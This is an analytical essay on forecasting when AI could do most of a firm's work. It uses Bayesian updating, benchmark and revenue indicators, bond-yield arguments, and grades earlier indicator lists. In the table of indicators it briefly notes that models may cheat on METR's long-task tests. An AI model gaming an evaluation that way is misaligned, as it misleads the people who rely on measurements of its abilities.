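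Company leaders have a reason to predict rapid progress because they are asking investors for large sums. Researchers who warn about AI attract more attention and funding when the danger seems close, and professional skeptics who change their minds may lose their audience. These incentives don't show that any particular forecast is wrong, and forecasters' past accuracy is a better guide to their reliability than guesses about their motives.

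Forecasters also influence one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people behind the most alarming November forecasts as a small world. If ten of them move their dates after reading the same METR report, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Mother Jones also reports that even within that community, most people think the most extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

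### Turning the arguments into a probability

The following calculation shows how someone might combine these disagreements into one number. The inputs are illustrative.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI automates AI research by the end of 2030. If it does, there is an 80% chance that by the end of 2034 AI could do most of an ordinary firm's work. If it does not, the chance is 25%. The overall probability is:

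0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.48 + 0.10 = 0.58

The table moves each input by 15 percentage points in either direction while holding the other two fixed.

| Input | Result if 15 points lower | Result if 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research by 2030 (60%) | 50% | 66% |
| Most firm work by 2034, with automated research (80%) | 49% | 67% |
| Most firm work by 2034, without it (25%) | 52% | 64% |
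| All three together | 35% | 81% |

A reader convinced by the November update might raise the first input to 90%, but the result would rise only to about 75% because the second input is still below 100%. Someone who shares Tadepalli's doubts might keep the first input at 60% but lower the second to 50%, which gives 40%. A forecaster who thinks automated research is 20% likely by 2030, and uses 50% and 10% for the other two inputs, gets 18%.

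The second input, whether automated AI research leads to AI that can do other jobs, deserves more attention than it usually gets. In November forecasters argued mostly about when AI would automate its own research, but anyone who already thinks that is likely by 2030 will learn more from evidence about the second input.

The 58% refers only to what AI could do. If there were then an even chance that firms would adopt it and growth would follow before the end of 2034, the probability of an economic transformation by that date would be 29%.

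## Which observations should change the estimate, and by how much

The illustrative estimate gave a 58% chance that by the end of 2034 AI could do most of an ordinary firm's work. New evidence should change that number, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. A forecaster asks how many times more probable an observation is if the event will happen than if it will not. This number is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

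new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 58% corresponds to odds of 0.58/0.42, or 1.38. If an observation is twice as likely when the event will happen as when it won't, it doubles the odds to 2.76, a probability of 73%. If it is half as likely, it halves the odds to 0.69, a probability of 41%.

How much a likelihood ratio changes the estimate depends on which event it refers to. The 58% combines a 60% chance that AI automates AI research by the end of 2030 with the chance of the capability in each case, which is 80% if research is automated by then and 25% if it isn't. An observation twice as likely if research will be automated as if it won't raises the 60% to 75%, but raises the final estimate only from 58% to 66%. Evidence that bears only on whether research will be automated cannot raise the final estimate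 above 80%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a model reaches some score on a benchmark with 80% probability if the event will happen and 40% if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 2, and the estimate rises to 73%. The model then does well on a second benchmark with the same two probabilities. Multiplying the odds by 2 again gives 85%, which is too high because a model that passes one test will usually pass the other. If the chance of passing the second test, given the first, is 95% if the event will happen and 90% if it won't, the second result has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, and the estimate should rise to about 75%.

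The same problem affects the evidence from Anthropic. METR's trend line includes three unreleased models, but two of them may add little new evidence. dprkay infers from their dates that these two are probably later versions of models the public already has, with scores only about 1.6 points higher, which is three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace.

Anthropic's own announcement adds even less. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company changed its stock-market filing. On November 2, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for a doubled pace of progress, and on November 10 that it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, without specifying which models or how much acceleration it expects. Only a day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that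 it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Someone who had already revised their estimate because of METR's report should hardly revise it again because of the filing.

### Eight indicators

No forecaster has published the thresholds below. They are proposals, chosen so that either reading would be somewhat surprising to people on one side.

| Indicator | Link it tests | Latest value | Reading that favors an early date | Reading that favors a late date |
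|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress at more than one AI company | Faster AI research | 1.9 times the earlier rate at Anthropic, 1.4 with other companies included | By the end of 2027, a second company improves at 1.5 times its own 2025 rate | Anthropic returns to about 15 points a year and nobody else speeds up |
| Research done without human help | Faster AI research | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August 2026, under supervision | 60% by the end of 2027, mostly unsupervised, with some results checked by outsiders | Below 40% |
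| 80% time horizon on new long tasks | Better models | About 3 hours on METR's older tasks in April 2026 | Over 60 hours by the end of 2027 | Under 15 hours |
| Complete paid projects | Whole jobs | 41% on the Remote Labor Index in November 2026 | 80% by the end of 2027, and similar success when the agent has to deal with the client | Below 60% |
| Revenue growth | Adoption | OpenAI and Anthropic together at $105 billion a year in August 2026 | $300 billion by August 2027 | Below $200 billion |
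| Compute growth | More inputs | The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 | Still growing 2.5-fold in 2028 | Less than doubles in some year before 2029 |
| Staff per unit of output | Adoption | No good national series; about 2% of US firms have cut staff because of AI | Hours per insurance claim or translated page fall 20% a year by 2029 | They fall less than 3% a year through 2030 |
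| Productivity statistics | Growth | US average of 1.9% a year since 1988; executives credit AI with about 0.2% | Over 4% a year for two years before 2031 | Below 2.5% through 2030 |

The time-horizon thresholds come from extending the earlier trends. Starting from 3.1 hours in April 2026, the 80% horizon would reach about 100 hours at the end of 2027 if it doubled every four months and 22 hours if it doubled every seven. A result under 15 hours would mean progress had fallen below even the long-run trend. For paid projects, reaching an 80% success rate would take a sixfold rise in the odds of success from November 2026. This is less demanding than it looks, because the odds rose 27-fold in a year.

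The next table shows how each reading would change the 58%, taken on its own. The likelihood ratios, in brackets, are judgments.

| Indicator | Next reading | Delay | How it can mislead | After the early reading | After the late reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace at more than one company | Anthropic's own analysis, promised in November for the following weeks | Months inside a company, up to a year in public | A company may be catching up or slowing down on purpose | 66% (1.4) | 49% (0.7) |
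| Research without human help | The companies' next progress reports; no fixed date | Weeks to months | Companies rate their own models and automate the easiest work first | 70% (1.7) | 43% (0.55) |
| 80% horizon | METR's tests of the next leading models; no fixed date | Weeks to months | Few long tasks, cheating, and tidier work than a real job | 66% (1.4) | 41% (0.5) |
| Complete paid projects | The next major model releases | Weeks | Developers may run the test themselves, and the projects omit clients | 73% (2) | 45% (0.6) |
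| Revenue growth | Anthropic's fourth-quarter results, early 2027 | Up to three months | Price changes, and sales counted on different bases | 62% (1.2) | 49% (0.7) |
| Compute growth | Cloud companies' results, early 2027 | Spending appears a year or more before the chips run | Dearer chips and memory raise spending without adding compute | 60% (1.1) | 45% (0.6) |
| Staff per unit of output | Annual US industry figures, during 2027 | One to three years after the capability | Offshoring, weak demand, or a change in what firms produce | 81% (3) | 45% (0.6) |
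| Productivity statistics | Quarterly US figures, early 2027 | Three years or more | Booms, revisions and uncounted investment in reorganizing | 78% (2.5) | 55% (0.9) |

Continued growth in compute until 2028 would barely raise the estimate because most people on both sides already expect it. If growth stopped earlier, that would lower the estimate by more. Strong productivity growth would change the estimate more than flat productivity would. Growth of 4% for two years would be hard to explain without AI doing a great deal of work, but if productivity stayed flat through 2030, firms could still be installing a capability that arrived in 2029.

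Flat productivity counts more strongly against an economic transformation by 2034, which had an illustrative probability of 29%. If flat figures are 0.6 times as likely when the transformation is coming as when it is not, that estimate falls to 20%.

The first three early readings largely depend on the same models, so a combined likelihood ratio of about 2, which gives 73%, is easier to defend than multiplying their separate ratios, which would give 82%. A fall in the hours needed per insurance claim would be more independent evidence, because it depends on whether ordinary firms can use the models.

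When regulation slows adoption, the delay is weak evidence about AI's abilities. Steve Newman's early-2025 essay *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* treats delay from inertia as more informative, since a sufficiently flexible system would adapt to a firm as a new employee does. An insurer's old claims database would therefore be a good explanation for slow adoption in 2027, but a less convincing one in 2031.

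### Why a second company matters

The pace of progress at OpenAI or Google may be the most useful thing to measure in 2027. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's thread of short posts that continued after METR's report, offers a rival explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. When reasoning models appeared in the second half of 2024, the leading score on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast, almost entirely because of OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not begin improving about twice as fast until late 2025.

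Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's acceleration. Both companies may instead have sped up because they learned to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, Anthropic a year after OpenAI. If so, the doubling is a one-time gain, and OpenAI's earlier gain did not lead to runaway progress.

This explanation fits the public scores well and accounts for the smaller figure of 1.4 that METR found when it included other companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggests another possible reason for that gap, which is that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. However, Rodriguez reports that Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced.

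If AI assistance caused OpenAI's acceleration, other companies with similar coding agents should speed up too, and OpenAI should accelerate again. If reinforcement learning caused it, OpenAI should stay on its current trend.

If Anthropic's pace held steady at twice its old rate, the result would be harder to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. By her argument, another year at twice the old rate would be evidence that AI was becoming steadily more useful to researchers. But OpenAI also maintained a doubled pace after 2024, when agents could not have been contributing much, so a steady pace alone would not be conclusive. Further acceleration would be stronger evidence for Cotra's explanation.

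Google could plausibly be the second company. It has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and Google employee Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. But frequent releases and staff remarks don't measure how fast Google is progressing. METR would need the scores of Google's unreleased models to compare Google's pace with Anthropic's.

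### Slowing down on purpose, and a quiet 2027

A company can also change these indicators by choice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that AI's risks depend on what its builders and governments decide. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic has moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January and paused general releases of new frontier models. Anthropic also bars each new frontier model from working on its successors for 14 days, except on safety. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

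Six weeks without progress would cut the yearly gain on Anthropic's index from 29 points to about 26, and the measured speed-up from 1.9 to 1.7. The real effect should be smaller because work on existing models continues. The pause in releases could distort public data much more, since Epoch AI's index might stay flat while Anthropic's internal models kept improving. A forecaster should check whether Anthropic chose the delay before treating a late reading in 2027 as evidence that AI has become harder to improve.

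The estimate should also fall if time passes without automated AI research. Suppose 25 points of the 60% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2030 fall in 2027. If 2027 ends without it, the chance that it arrives in the remaining three years is (60 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 47%, and the estimate for the firm's work falls from 58% to 51%.

Someone persuaded by the November forecasts might start with a 90% chance that AI research is automated by 2030, including 50 points in 2027. If 2027 passed without it, that chance would fall to 80%, and their estimate for transformative AI by 2034 would fall from about 75% to 69%. It should probably fall further, because a miss would also discredit the methods that produced the 2027 date. But in this calculation, the 2034 estimate depends little on automated research arriving in any particular year.

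### Interest rates and bond prices

Financial markets might reveal what investors with money at stake expect. Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish made the best-known version of this argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), whose title refers to the efficient-market hypothesis. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should push up real interest rates, the rates that remain after subtracting inflation. In simplified form:

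r = ρ + x + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, x is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ is how fast extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, x is 0, γ is 1 and g is 2%, then r is 3%.

If everyone were certain that growth would jump to 30% after 2034, average growth over the next 30 years would be 22.5%, and a 30-year bond would have to pay about 23.5% a year. Nobody has seen yields anything like that. Halperin and colleagues concluded from the low long-term rates of early 2023 that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years, whether it went well or badly.

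Bond yields are clearly too low for investors to be certain of transformative AI, but investors could still give it a substantial chance without a clear effect on yields. An economic transformation by 2034 would make people hundreds of times richer in 30 years, so a bond payment then would be worth almost nothing to them. If investors gave that outcome a 29% probability, today's bond price would fall by about 29%. Over 30 years, that would raise the yield by only 1.1 percentage points, from 3% to 4.1%. Government borrowing or a change in central-bank policy could easily cause or hide a rise of that size.

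The formula also treats everyone as one average consumer. If AI makes investors rich and puts clerks out of work, worried clerks may save more, which lowers rates. AI companies' borrowing to build data centers pushes rates up, whether or not the investment pays off. A trader who disagrees with the market also has trouble profiting. Betting against long-term bonds can pay off early if other investors start to agree, but the trader could run out of money first.

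*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields on both ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple economic model, this means investors lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely.

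The result counts against the idea that each release made investors expect explosive growth. It is weaker evidence about AI itself. There were few major releases in those two years, and other economic news arrived in the same weeks. Yields could also fall after a release that improved on earlier models if investors had expected an even better one. All of the releases predate the events of 2025 and 2026.

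Bond yields should get a small weight for now. If 30-year real yields rose by two percentage points and neither public borrowing nor central-bank policy explained the change, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would be reasonable, which would raise the estimate from 58% to 67%. Unchanged yields might justify a ratio of 0.95, which would lower the estimate from 58% to 57%.

### What earlier lists got right

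Newman published his indicators before most of the evidence existed, so they can be graded fairly. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. He expected that if AGI were only a few years away, there would be major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. The grades below are judgments based on evidence up to December 2026.

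| Newman's indicator | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning improves broadly and reliably | Near-perfect scores in research-level mathematics, but weak results in designing evaluations | Partly met |
| AI handles work that needs a firm's own context | Better at professional tasks, but still below Epoch AI's standard for employees | Partly met |
| Fewer silly mistakes and more resistance to trickery | Agents can run long projects but still misread simple requests | Partly met |
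| Firms widely adopt agents | Common in large firms, mostly in a few functions | Partly met |
| People use AI for long tasks | Yes in software and AI research, with many failures | Partly met |
| AI spreads beyond early adopters by adapting like a new employee | About a quarter of US businesses use AI, but few give it whole processes | Not met |
| A larger model advances on many fronts | Claude Mythos Preview, a few months after Newman's preferred date | Met |
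| Spending on data centers keeps multiplying | Growth of about 70% a year | Met |
| A breakthrough as big as reasoning models every year | Models still do not learn on the job as employees do | Not met |

By Newman's own rule, AGI looks unlikely in the next year or two. This hardly affects a forecast for 2034, and his slow scenario has done no better. In that scenario, AI only doubles the speed of researchers looking for breakthroughs, and investment may fall. In fact, spending has kept growing quickly, and Anthropic's staff report a much larger productivity gain, though they probably exaggerate it. The slow scenario's prediction that AI would improve most on tidy tasks with checkable answers was more accurate.

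Newman thought the most important question was probably how much AI was speeding up AI research, but doubted that anyone outside the companies could find out. METR's visit to Anthropic partly solved that problem.

The AI Futures Project's grades for *AI 2027* are another list. Newman objected on Second Thoughts that April's average of 65% hid a large gap between researchers' productivity gain, at only 17% of the predicted level, and revenue, at 80%. The project replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction, and after METR's report Lifland and colleagues judged that AI's effect on research was also ahead of the scenario.

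A single average score can hide the disagreement that matters most. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* avoids this by reporting rapidly growing revenue and the first signs of AI building itself alongside AI's continuing trouble running a business.

A 2025 joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk* set out where *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agree. Both sides thought that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate soon and that AI might still keep failing at mundane tasks. They also agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until something much stronger arrived, and that such a system would not be normal if it came soon. Evidence for these shared predictions cannot favor either side. A system that could run an insurer's claims department for a year without supervision would be much better evidence for deciding between them.

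### Observations that would barely matter

Another saturated benchmark should barely change the estimate. For example, the best models might have a 98% chance of mastering some new test in 2027 if AI will be able to do most of a firm's work by 2034, and a 94% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.04, and seeing the models master the test would raise the estimate from 58% to 59%. A saturated test also stops measuring improvement. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that AI's mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even as AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

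Forecasters who change their minds after METR's report provide little new evidence to anyone who has already read it. According to Rodriguez, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research now puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Ryan Greenblatt called the report a big update.

Anthropic's six-week delay is also too short to change the estimate much. If the 58% were spread evenly over the eight years to the end of 2034, losing six weeks would reduce it by less than one percentage point, even if every other company waited too.

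A failure to master a benchmark would be more informative than another success. In the same example, the chance of failure is 2% if the capability is coming and 6% if it isn't, so a failure should lower the estimate to about 32%. The forecaster would first have to check the test for broken questions, which FrontierMath had until Epoch AI corrected it.
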